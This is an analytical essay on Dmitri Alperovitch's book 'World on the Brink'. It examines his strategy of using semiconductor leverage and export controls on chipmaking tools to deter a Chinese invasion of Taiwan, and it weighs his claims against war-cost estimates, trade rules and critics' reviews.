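# Semiconductors and AI in Dmitri Alperovitch's "World on the Brink"

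## The book and its plan for competing with China

In *World on the Brink*, Dmitri Alperovitch and Garrett M. Graff argue that the United States is in a second Cold War, with China, and that its most urgent task is to keep China from invading Taiwan. PublicAffairs published the book on April 30, 2024, with the subtitle *How America Can Beat China in the Race for the Twenty-First Century*. Alperovitch, the lead author, is a computer-security entrepreneur turned foreign-policy analyst. Graff is a journalist and former editor of *Politico* magazine. Their plan relies mainly on semiconductors, or chips, for economic leverage. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and China relies on foreign equipment to make its own.

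### From hacking cases to China policy

Alperovitch emigrated from Russia in 1994, at 13, and went into computer security. In January 2010 Google asked the firm where he then worked for help with a break-in that Google thought had also hit dozens of other companies. He recalled in April 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*, that the investigation led to the Chinese government. The hackers were stealing intellectual property and had also got into the Gmail accounts of Tibetan activists. Alperovitch named the case Operation Aurora.

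More such cases followed. In 2011 Alperovitch briefed White House national security staff and pressed them to punish China. One official replied that the Chinese could not innovate as long as they kept stealing. Alperovitch thought history showed otherwise, because the Soviet Union stole the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project and then designed the hydrogen bomb itself. He later co-founded CrowdStrike, now one of the world's largest cybersecurity companies. In 2020 he left to start the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, so that he could work on China.

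The book applies a lesson from those years, that blocking one malicious email achieved little because the senders learned and adapted. DomainTools' *Brink and You'll Miss It* (2024) quotes Alperovitch's conclusion about the Night Dragon hackers, that the real question for Washington was "How do we stop China?" He also publicly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine about three months before it began, and the book makes use of that record. Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, complains in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* that the book sometimes relies on Alperovitch's standing instead of making an argument.

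### A second Cold War, with Taiwan as its Berlin

According to Harris, the book dates the new Cold War from about 2014. Alperovitch argues for the label mostly by pointing to similarities to the first Cold War. In a mid-2024 interview with The Wire China, he listed ten, including a nuclear arms race, a race to the Moon, a scramble for military bases, economic warfare, and a level of espionage that he thinks exceeds anything in the first Cold War.

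The usual objection to the Cold War comparison is that the United States and China trade far more than Washington and Moscow ever did. Alperovitch gave two answers in ChinaTalk's *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, a 2024 interview with Jordan Schneider. He said that both countries are already reducing their interdependence, and that people forget how much the Soviet bloc bought and borrowed from the West, whose technology ran the Soviet oil and gas industry. He grants that the scale was different, but the difference matters more than he allows. His own economic strategy depends on it, since a threat to withhold chips has force because China buys so many.

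Alperovitch may be more cautious about the Cold War parallel in the book than in conversation. According to Petersen's *Tackling the China Challenge in a World on the Brink*, the book stresses that this Cold War differs significantly from the last, because China is part of the world economy and because Beijing wants to change international rules, whereas Moscow tried to change governments. But Alperovitch told a Council on Foreign Relations interviewer that his research had convinced him the two conflicts were "almost exactly the same". The Bulwark's *How to Deter a Dragon* agrees that "Cold War Two" is real but argues that his recommendations would harm American interests around the world.

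Alperovitch compares Taiwan to West Berlin, the Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. He told the city's story at length in a 2024 essay for Foreign Affairs, *Taiwan Is the New Berlin*. Soviet forces could have taken West Berlin easily, and from 1948 Moscow kept trying to push the Western powers out. Truman supplied the city by air, and Eisenhower refused an ultimatum to withdraw. In July 1961 Kennedy told Americans on television that the United States would defend it, and warned that the crisis could end in a nuclear exchange. A little over two weeks later, East Germany began to build the Wall. Kennedy was relieved, reasoning that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not wall off a city he meant to seize. Alperovitch argues that the détente of the 1970s could not have happened while Berlin remained a daily threat of war.

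Alperovitch wants a figurative wall across the Taiwan Strait, part military and part economic. The military part would be enough anti-ship missiles, mines and air defences to make an invasion look futile. The economic part, which involves chips, would mean that even a successful invasion would ruin China's prosperity.

The essay concedes that Taiwan matters more to China than Berlin did to the Soviet Union. It also concedes that Kennedy openly committed to defending West Berlin, whereas official American policy has been "strategic ambiguity", which leaves open whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Critics have faulted the comparison for opposite reasons. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Taiwan Is No Berlin* argues that it understates the stakes, because NATO might well have survived the loss of West Berlin. Harris thinks it may overstate them, and faults the book for omitting the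 scholars who warn against doing so.

Alperovitch believes the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is greatest between 2028 and 2032. He told ChinaTalk that his reasoning is based largely on the political timeline of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Xi will probably secure another five-year term in 2027 and have his new appointees in place by the second half of 2028. That year Taiwan may change presidents, and the United States has the Los Angeles Olympics and a presidential election. The book opens with a fictional invasion a few days after that election. By 2032 Xi will be 79 and his term will be ending. Alperovitch expects Taiwanese and Japanese rearmament and new allied submarines to make an invasion nearly impossible from the mid-2030s.

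Alperovitch argues that the United States has to get through a limited stretch of years, and he writes in the Foreign Affairs essay that "stalling" can win. Schneider objected that Xi, unlike Vladimir Putin, has started no wars in more than a decade in power. Alperovitch still called Xi a gambler, and said that even a 5 percent chance of invasion would justify doing everything possible to prevent it. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on knowing Xi's intentions.

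### Four steps, and where chips fit

The second half of the book sets out the plan in four steps, with a chapter for each:

- "Enable Innovation" deals with chips, skilled immigration, industrial policy and economic controls on China.
- "Defend Innovation" deals with the theft of intellectual property and with the Pentagon's habit of buying a few very expensive weapons when it needs many cheap ones.
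- "Say Yes to Our Friends" proposes a Treaty of Allied Market Economies. If China singled out one member for economic punishment, the others would answer together with trade barriers, sanctions and export controls.
- "Say No to Distractions" would shrink American commitments in Europe and the Middle East, and would judge policy toward Russia by its effect on China.

Chips belong mainly to the first step, and Petersen calls them the key to it. Kirkus Reviews' *World on the Brink* quotes the book as saying that the United States "needs to prioritize two broad enablers of innovation—semiconductor chips and immigration". The Kirkus reviewer felt that so much emphasis on chips "seems a stretch" but came away convinced. The chapter's two aims for the industry are to bring some advanced chipmaking back to America and to keep China from what the book calls "chip breakout", the point at which it could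 sustain advanced production on its own.

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that, as he argues in the book, whoever dominates four technologies will determine the course of the century. All four depend on two inputs. The table shows who he said was ahead in each in the 2024 interviews.

| Field | What he has in mind | Who led in 2024, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI models and autonomous systems | United States, though not by a lot |
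| Biotech | Medicine, synthetic biology, biomanufacturing | United States |
| Space | Reusable rockets, satellites in low Earth orbit | United States |
| Green energy | Electric vehicles, batteries, solar, wind | China, by a wide margin |
| Semiconductors (input) | Advanced and older chips | Mixed |
| Critical minerals (input) | Above all processing and refining | China, with roughly 90 percent of it |

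### Unidirectional entanglement

*World on the Brink* sums up its strategy in a sentence that Joshua Huminski quotes in his Diplomatic Courier review: "We must increase our leverage over China and decrease its leverage over us." Alperovitch calls the resulting trade policy "unidirectional entanglement", meaning trade that leaves China more dependent on the United States in critical fields, and the United States less dependent on China.

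In CyberWire's *The Global Race for the 21st Century* (2024), Alperovitch explained from Beijing's point of view why the second half of that definition matters. Suppose Xi sees that America cannot do without Chinese minerals, batteries and chips. He may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that threatening to cut them off would keep America out of a war. If America stays out, so do Japan and Australia, and Taiwan fights alone. Reducing American dependence removes the premise of that reasoning. China's dependence on America also gives Washington a threat of its own. Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington could warn Beijing that an invasion would, at a minimum, cut China off from critical technologies and ruin its economy.

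Under full decoupling, meaning an end to trade between the United States and China, America could no longer threaten to cut off sales, because China would already have stopped buying. Alperovitch adds that the trade, which he puts at about $600 billion, is too large to stop, and that America's allies would refuse to join in.

Ordinary free trade has the opposite fault from his point of view. Buyers go to the cheapest supplier, and nobody asks who ends up dependent on whom. He would have governments ask that question product by product:

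- Toys can stay as they are. About 85 percent of imported toys sold in the United States come from China, he says, and he doesn't mind.
- For critical minerals, America and its allies should build refining capacity outside China.
- For chips, America should go on selling China almost everything except the most advanced AI processors, while refusing it the tools and materials to make its own.

Alperovitch would treat AI models much as he treats chips. He would let a Chinese firm build a scheduling app on an American model, but he does not want China to build models itself.

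The policy works only while China cannot replace what it buys, and the threat of being cut off gives China a strong reason to look for substitutes. Alperovitch acknowledged to ChinaTalk that Beijing has been working to reduce its dependence for a decade or more, and that China may eventually build a complete chip industry. He is betting that this would take decades if America and its allies gave no help.

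### How a chip is made

That bet depends on how the chip industry divides its work. Nvidia, for example, designs the leading GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once and are the main type of chip used for AI. It owns no chip factories, which are called fabs, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

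Inside the fab, machines build the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then uses a patterned plate, called a mask, to project a pattern onto the coating. Developing the photoresist uncovers parts of the surface, where other machines etch material away or add it. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Finally, the manufacturer cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and packages them.

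The industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a node and labels it in nanometres. Smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips, although the label no longer measures any particular part of the circuit. Advanced chips come from the newest nodes, while foundational chips, also called legacy or mature chips, come from older ones. Nearly all electronics need foundational chips. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

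In Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*, Alperovitch said that advanced chips are designed in the United States and made in fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, using lithography machines from the Netherlands and chemicals largely from Japan. American and Japanese companies also make much of the other equipment in a fab. Taiwan is strongest in logic chips, which process data, and South Korea in memory chips, which store it. Schell, Diamond and Ellis, in *Silicon Triangle Introduction*, cite an industry executive's estimate that the inputs to a typical finished chip may cross national borders hundreds of times.

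No country, including the United States, can make advanced chips alone. A step that only one or a few suppliers can do is a chokepoint, where those suppliers or their governments can cut a buyer off. Alperovitch told Quartz that China would need well over a decade to reproduce the whole chain at home. Chokepoints also constrain the United States. American companies need Taiwan's fabs, and Washington cannot fully shut China out of the equipment market without Dutch and Japanese help, so the chip policy in step one depends heavily on the alliances in step three.

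### What winning would mean

Harris finds the plan coherent but doubts that it has a clear end. Some passages suggest that China might slowly reform, others that the Communist Party might accept a lesser place in the world and coexist with Washington. He points out that the first Cold War ended only when the Soviet Union disappeared. He also doubts that the plan sets priorities. The book says that America cannot "be the world's policeman", but the next paragraph says it should "focus on one thing: winning", which covers winning the peace, the economic contest, the technological race and the competition for allies. Harris does not see how a country could pursue all of that without overextending itself.

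Alperovitch has described the endgame more plainly in interviews than the book seems to. "I'm perfectly willing to coexist with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he told ChinaTalk, distinguishing his position from that of Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, two prominent China hawks who want victory over it. He told The Wire China that the Party could last for decades or even centuries. In April 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the end state was "really a continued fight", economic and technological and with luck never military. Victory, in his account, is therefore a condition that America has to maintain indefinitely. He said the Party's fall would solve little, because a nationalist government in Beijing would want Taiwan too.

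Alperovitch's answer on priorities is weaker. He says that preventing an invasion of Taiwan should be the overarching focus of American foreign policy. Asked how to achieve it, though, he told ChinaTalk that nobody knows what will suffice to deter Xi and that "you have to do it all", which is what worries Harris. Huminski, a much warmer reviewer, notes that the book does not account for American politics. A contest without an end date would need many successive governments to keep to the same plan.

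It is also unclear what China would gain by leaving Taiwan alone. The Wire China's interviewer asked whether treating Chinese prosperity as a threat might make conflict more likely. Alperovitch replied that his concern was who owned the production of the four technologies and two inputs, not prosperity itself. Later in the interview he said that America must remain the number one economic power, and in April 2025 he said the goal was to ensure that China never becomes richer or more powerful than the United States. Deterrence requires Xi to believe that restraint preserves something worth having, but Washington cannot threaten to take away technologies that it already withholds in peacetime.

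## Taiwan's chip factories, war and deterrence

### How much Taiwan makes

*World on the Brink* claims that Taiwan supplies "nearly 40 percent of new computing power manufactured every year worldwide", as quoted by Kirkus Reviews. In interviews with both CyberWire and the Council on Foreign Relations, Alperovitch instead counted semiconductors, saying that Taiwan makes about 40 percent of all of them and 90 percent or more of the advanced ones.

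Computing power measures how much calculation the new chips can do. One advanced processor can add more of it than a great many simple chips, and a sensor adds almost none. The book's figure probably comes from Chris Miller's history *Chip War*. That book puts Taiwan's share of new computing power at 37 percent, according to Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*.

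The claim that Taiwan makes 40 percent of all chips is harder to defend. Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips in 2024 and 31 percent for less advanced ones, according to a Bloomberg Economics study that Insurance Journal (2026) carried in February. South Korea leads in memory chips. Alperovitch himself said in The Cipher Brief's *The U.S., China and Avoiding World War III* that most chips produced are older ones. If Taiwan makes less than a third of the older logic chips, it is unlikely to make 40 percent of all chips.

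The 90 percent figure is better sourced but becoming dated. Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem* quotes an industry study that found 92 percent of capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. Different years and definitions of "advanced" probably explain most of the gap between that number and Bloomberg's 62 percent. Taiwan's share is higher still at the newest node.

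People often repeat such figures without their definitions. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) says TSMC alone makes more than half of all the world's chips. Bloomberg's figure for TSMC is 70 percent of foundry revenue, which leaves out companies that make their own chips. Even the lower figures show a severe dependence. Miller said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology* that Taiwan makes almost all the GPUs that run AI in data centres.

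### Where the $10 trillion comes from

Alperovitch told Quartz that an invasion could wipe out as much as $10 trillion of economic value. He named no source, but the number matches a January 2024 estimate by Bloomberg Economics. *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, in The Columbian, describes the method behind that estimate. Bloomberg updated the estimate in the February 2026 study.

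Both versions estimate the loss of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, in the first year of a war between the United States and China. They combine three kinds of damage:

- **Missing chips.** Factories that make electronics, machinery and vehicles cut production in line with the fall in chip supply, and their own suppliers then lose business.
- **Lost trade.** In the 2026 version, trade between the United States and China stops completely. American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliates, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia.
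- **Financial panic.** The 2026 version assumes a market shock about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The shortage of chips does the most harm, according to The Jerusalem Post, which ran the 2024 analysis. The table compares the two versions. The figure for China's loss in 2024 comes from the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict*.

| First-year effect of a US-China war | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
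|---|---|---|
| World GDP | down 10.2% (about $10 trillion) | down 9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) |
| China's GDP | down 16.7% | down 11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | down 40% | down 40% |
| Production of advanced electronics | down 85% | down 75% outside China |
| Production in other sectors that use chips | down 62% | down 65% outside China |
| World GDP if all production that uses chips stopped | down 14% | down more than 15% |

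The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a factory short of chips cannot work around the shortage, and there is good evidence for this. Miller points out that during the 2020 and 2021 shortage, carmakers parked thousands of nearly complete cars while they waited for one last chip. The OECD finds that fabs can rarely replace one another, because a plant set up for power chips cannot make logic or memory. Stockpiles would reduce the losses for a while. Other choices could make the estimate too low. The 2026 version leaves out any interruption to Chinese critical minerals, and it assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg based its assumption of a 40 percent loss for Taiwan on other modern wars.

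Alperovitch told CyberWire that taking Taiwan's chip capacity offline would cost the world about $10 trillion in the first year, and then described a war with the United States as a further danger. Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate already includes that war, so he overstates the cost of losing the fabs alone, which would still be large. In Bloomberg's 2026 blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent and output in sectors that use older chips falls by 30 percent.

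### Geography and the silicon shield

Alperovitch would want to defend Taiwan even if it made no chips. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first reason is its geography. Taiwan sits in the middle of the first island chain, the line from Japan to the Philippines where American allies and bases hem in the Chinese navy. The strait to Taiwan's west is only about 300 feet deep, too shallow to hide a submarine, but the water off its east coast is about 12,000 feet deep. Chinese submarines based there could threaten the sea routes to Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. He pointed out that General Douglas MacArthur called Taiwan an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" in 1950, long before chips were important.

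Some people in Taiwan, including former president Tsai Ing-wen, have hoped that chips would protect the island. According to this theory of a "silicon shield", China needs Taiwan's chip industry intact and so will not attack. Alperovitch gave two reasons for rejecting the theory in the same interview.

He argues first that Xi puts national security, and above all unification with Taiwan, ahead of the economy. Xi cracked down on China's technology companies, made it harder for foreign firms to do business and approved an abrasive style of diplomacy, all of which hurt the economy. These examples show that Xi will accept some losses for political ends. They are weaker evidence that he would accept a loss on the scale Bloomberg describes, which would do far more damage in a year than any of those policies did.

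His second reason is that China intends to stop needing Taiwan's chips. Xi's industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", called for independence in chipmaking and other technologies. Alperovitch said China was going to miss that target, largely because of American export controls. But Xi is thinking about an invasion several years away, and "in his mind at least" China may be making its own chips by then, so wrecked fabs in Taiwan would not matter much to him.

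The two reasons conflict, because Xi would not need to wait for chip independence if he cared little about economic loss. If he is waiting for it, then dependence restrains him, and the shield works until he believes that China can do without Taiwan. That is a good argument for Alperovitch's policy of keeping China dependent. It also means that Xi's beliefs matter more than the facts. Alperovitch thinks a complete Chinese chip industry is decades away, but an overconfident Xi could attack long before then.

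Miller also doubts that the chip industry shields Taiwan. He notes that Germany bet that energy trade would make Russia more peaceful, but Russia ruined its gas industry's future anyway. He thinks Taiwan would be wiser to spend on its defences.

### Making the fabs useless to an invader

Alperovitch wants Washington to make two threats about chips before any invasion. The first is that China would not get working control of TSMC's fabs, whether or not the United States joined the war. He told Quartz that there were "numerous ways" to ensure this, including sabotaging the equipment or cutting off maintenance, new machines and chemicals.

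McKinney and Peter Harris, who later reviewed *World on the Brink*, went further in *Broken Nest* (2021), urging Taiwan and the United States to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities. Their model was Sweden, which deterred Nazi Germany partly by threatening to wreck its own iron mines. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism triggered by an invasion, along with plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers.

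The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that there is no need to destroy captured fabs because they would soon fail without American tools and servicing. Talk of destroying them also helps Beijing, whose officials have accused Washington of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and could weaken Taiwanese will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own forces would need advanced chips for their missiles during the war.

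Withholding service is the better option, though it may hardly be needed, because TSMC has said that its fabs would be inoperable after an invasion, according to *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*. In its study, Bloomberg expects fighting near the plants, cyberattacks on their power supply and engineers unwilling to work under siege.

The threat is a weak deterrent, though. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and that Beijing would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Losing the fabs would therefore not remove China's reason to invade. But disabling them can keep China from coming out of the war with the world's best chip factories.

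### Barring China from buying chips

Alperovitch's second threat is that an invasion would leave China unable to buy chips from anyone. The legal tool would be the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad. In Quartz's account of the interview, the rule covers goods made with "a certain percentage of U.S. intellectual property components", but this appears to confuse it with a different rule.

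The foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the US Export Administration Regulations, has no percentage threshold. A chip made abroad can fall under it in either of two ways:

- The chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

The relevant version of the rule must also cover that type of chip and the country or buyer it is going to. If it does, the seller may need an American licence, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

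Under the de minimis rule in section 734.4, US controls generally apply to a foreign product when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

Alperovitch's conclusion is still mostly right after the correction. He said that every semiconductor is made partly with American equipment and designs, and under the equipment test a single American tool can be enough to bring a chip under the rule. But the rule does not currently cover every chip bound for China. Washington would have to issue a version for the whole country, as it did for Russia on February 24, 2022, the day the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

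Efforts to cut off Russia's chip supply had mixed results. Large chipmakers stopped selling to Russia, and its imports fell in 2022 but recovered as traders shipped chips through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group, estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", which include chips, were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level. Russia often paid more for these goods.

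Smugglers can supply the relatively few chips that Russia's weapons factories need, but under an embargo no smuggling network could replace the hundreds of billions that China's electronics industry uses each year. Still, China makes many older chips itself and could keep much of its weapons production going. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy* warns that chips are small and valuable and routinely pass through third countries such as Malaysia. It also warns that an embargo would require lasting support from European and Japanese firms that depend on Chinese customers.

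The threat of an embargo would do most to deter China if America stayed out of the fighting. China might then hope to take Taiwan and keep buying from South Korea, Japan and the United States, which the embargo would prevent. In a war with America, China should expect trade to stop anyway, and the loss of Taiwan's fabs would leave few advanced chips for anyone to sell.

### Would the threat deter Xi?

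Alperovitch wants to deter Xi with a threat to China's economy, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Xi "does not seem to be motivated much by economic factors". If he is right about Xi, the threat looks weak. The Council on Foreign Relations article on TSMC likewise states that if China uses force, it will already have accepted the economic costs.

McKinney and Harris considered this objection in 2021. They allowed that China might one day invade whatever the consequences, but thought policy should not assume that its leaders are irrational. Beijing has other core interests, including economic growth, order at home and the Communist Party's legitimacy, and it has set modernisation targets for 2035 and 2049. A severe chip shortage would endanger all of these and stall China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. On this view, an embargo could worry even a leader who cares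 little about living standards, because he wants a stronger state and the embargo would weaken it.

The embargo threat should also outlast the silicon shield, which fails once China can do without Taiwan's chips. An embargo remains a threat until China can also do without chips from other countries. Neither deters Xi if he is confident that China has reached that point.

Alperovitch's answer to the doubt, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is that nobody knows what will suffice, so America should try everything. That is sensible for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, but less helpful for expensive ones. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger (2023), who broadly shares Alperovitch's alarm about China, weighs wider limits on selling China chipmaking technology to prolong its reliance on imported chips, but warns that they could be costly for the United States.

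McKinney and Harris also thought that no single punishment would be enough and that several together might be. But they paired punishment with reassurance. Washington would state that it did not plan to support an independent Taiwanese state, so that Beijing could put off unification without feeling that it was losing Taiwan for good. The reassurance matters because threats alone may not deter a leader who thinks that Taiwan is slipping away and that waiting would be worse than being punished.

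### How much Taiwan matters

Harris's review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs accepts that Taiwan is geographically and economically important to the West, but faults the book for neglecting the case against overstating that importance. James Lindsay, who interviewed Alperovitch for the Council on Foreign Relations, described one such argument, that if Washington declares Taiwan vital and then cannot defend it with sacrifices Americans will accept, it will either have its bluff called or have to fight a war it has not prepared for.

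Alperovitch thinks America would "lose Asia" if it lost Taiwan. He expects that Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would start appeasing Beijing because America would look distant and weak, much as Central Asian states have to defer to Russia. China would then dominate a region with almost 40 percent of the world's GDP, though he does not expect it to go on to invade Japan or the Philippines.

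This is a forecast about how America's allies would behave, and they might do the opposite. Japan and South Korea are far richer and better armed than Kazakhstan, and the fall of Taiwan could push them to arm faster. McKinney and Harris suggested that Washington should warn Beijing that it might let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons if China invaded. If the allies did arm faster, Taiwan's loss would still hurt the United States badly, but China would face stronger and more hostile neighbours instead of compliant ones.

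## Cutting China off from chipmaking tools and building fabs elsewhere

### The machines in a fab

An embargo on chips threatens China only while it has to buy them abroad, so Alperovitch wants to keep it from making its own by cutting off its access to chipmaking equipment. He told CyberWire that American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the vast majority of the machines a fab needs.

| Machine | What it does | Main suppliers |
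|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types |
| Coating and developing | Applies the photoresist and washes it away | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron |
| Etching | Removes material | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
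| Ion implantation | Fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US) |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects between steps | KLA (US) |

A new kind of chipmaking machine takes many years to develop, and toolmakers refine each one on their customers' production lines. Newcomers struggle to get that chance because chipmakers rarely try an unproven tool unless they have to. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one unreliable machine can ruin wafers that have already cost thousands of dollars.

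Lithography is the hardest step to replace. The better of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and "immersion" models sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns, but air and glass absorb it, so ASML's EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turning them into plasma. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, which gives Washington legal leverage over the machine.

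A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one layer's pattern across several DUV exposures. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips that way, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, later did the same for Huawei. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

Machines already in Chinese fabs still depend on their makers for spare parts and recalibration. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training among ASML's services. Alperovitch told CyberWire that if the three countries withheld parts and maintenance as well as new machines, China's chip industry would "collapse, effectively". That probably overstates the short-run effect, since the Chinese memory maker YMTC kept producing after American toolmakers pulled their engineers out in October 2022. But other countries' suppliers had not withdrawn, and a joint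 cut-off would do more damage.

### No help to any Chinese fab

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that America and its allies should give Chinese fabs "no assistance whatsoever" at any process node. That means no equipment, no precursor chemicals (the compounds that deposition machines turn into layers), no masks and no photoresist. China would have to recreate the entire supply chain alone. In Semafor's *Dmitri Alperovitch says Washington on Cold War footing against China* (2024), he said the aim was to leave China "dependent on buying chips from us".

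This proposal conflicts somewhat with his case against decoupling, which is that a country that stops trading can no longer threaten to cut off trade. Chinese fabs that need ASML's engineers are also dependent, and Washington could threaten to withdraw service to deter an invasion. Alperovitch would give up that threat by withdrawing service in peacetime. In his defence, a phone maker has to keep buying chips, whereas a lithography machine can keep making them for decades. That is a good reason to stop selling new machines, but a weaker reason to stop servicing old ones.

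### The controls in force

Actual policy is much narrower. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking, as Wilse-Samson recounts in *High Technology Competition*. The threshold for logic chips was roughly 16 nanometres. In December 2024, the administration extended the restrictions to more types of equipment and about 140 more companies.

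The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. It began requiring export licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines in September 2023 and for older immersion models a year later. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

Chinese fabs that make older chips could still buy most of what they wanted. Alperovitch told a House committee in April 2026 (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*) that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016. The American share fell from 23 percent to 9 percent, and he offered this as proof that American controls cannot work alone.

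He is right about that, but the percentages are easy to misread. By his figures, imports from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. American toolmakers also build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and those do not count as imports from the United States. The 9 percent figure therefore understates American companies' share of the Chinese market and Washington's influence over it.

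The main proposal for tightening the controls is the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026), it would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which Washington would apply its own controls to their companies. Alperovitch told the committee that he supported the bill. He also wanted controls on DUV equipment, use of the foreign direct product rule to get other countries to comply, and priority for American fabs when machines are scarce.

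The MATCH Act would do less than Alperovitch proposed in 2024, but the Dutch government already objects to it. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal expects China to provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns about it on November 30, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). As of December 4, 2026, the bill had not become law.

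The Trump administration has not consistently favoured tighter rules either. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in December 2025, Alperovitch said he was hearing of officials who wanted to relax the controls on equipment.

ASML, the most important tool company, is based in the Netherlands, a US ally, so a total ban requires the Dutch to agree or be forced to comply. Washington might be able to force them by threatening ASML's supply of American parts, but this would also give European and Japanese toolmakers a reason to design those parts out of their machines.

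### Why older chips worry him more

Alperovitch complained to ChinaTalk that Washington is "so enamored" with leading-edge chips that it forgets foundational ones, which he called "way more important for everything" because all electronics need them. He summed up American policy as letting China "own all that". In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, he said China might dominate these chips within five years.

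In his 2026 testimony, Alperovitch called the danger a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz", after the narrow waterway through which much of the world's oil passes. China already has more chipmaking capacity than any other country. According to Alperovitch, its published targets for 2030 are to supply 80 percent of its own market and 56 percent of the world's, and it is backing them with the kind of state support it gave steel, solar panels and electric vehicles. If China comes close to those targets, it could retaliate against controls on advanced chips by withholding simple ones.

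Something like this happened in October 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China. Nexperia's chips are cheap and among the least sophisticated in a car, but Honda still stopped production at a factory in Mexico before the end of the month.

China's hold over foundational chips is weaker than ASML's over EUV, because many companies know how to make these chips. A government willing to pay could have new fabs running in a few years. But few companies will build a fab to compete with subsidised Chinese prices, so governments have to pay for new fabs before a crisis if they want to have them during one.

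Alperovitch's complaint that older chips have been neglected is fair with regard to subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories but reserved only $2 billion for older chips. He acknowledged to ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had pushed for somewhat more. The department eventually awarded about $3 billion to Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, which mostly make older chips, and about $25 billion to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung.

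On trade, Washington has done more than his complaint suggests, although slowly:

- The tariff on Chinese chips rose from 25 to 50 percent on January 1, 2025.
- In December 2024, the Biden administration opened a case on Chinese foundational chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. A year later the Trump administration found China's practices unfair, but set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027 and left the later rate open.
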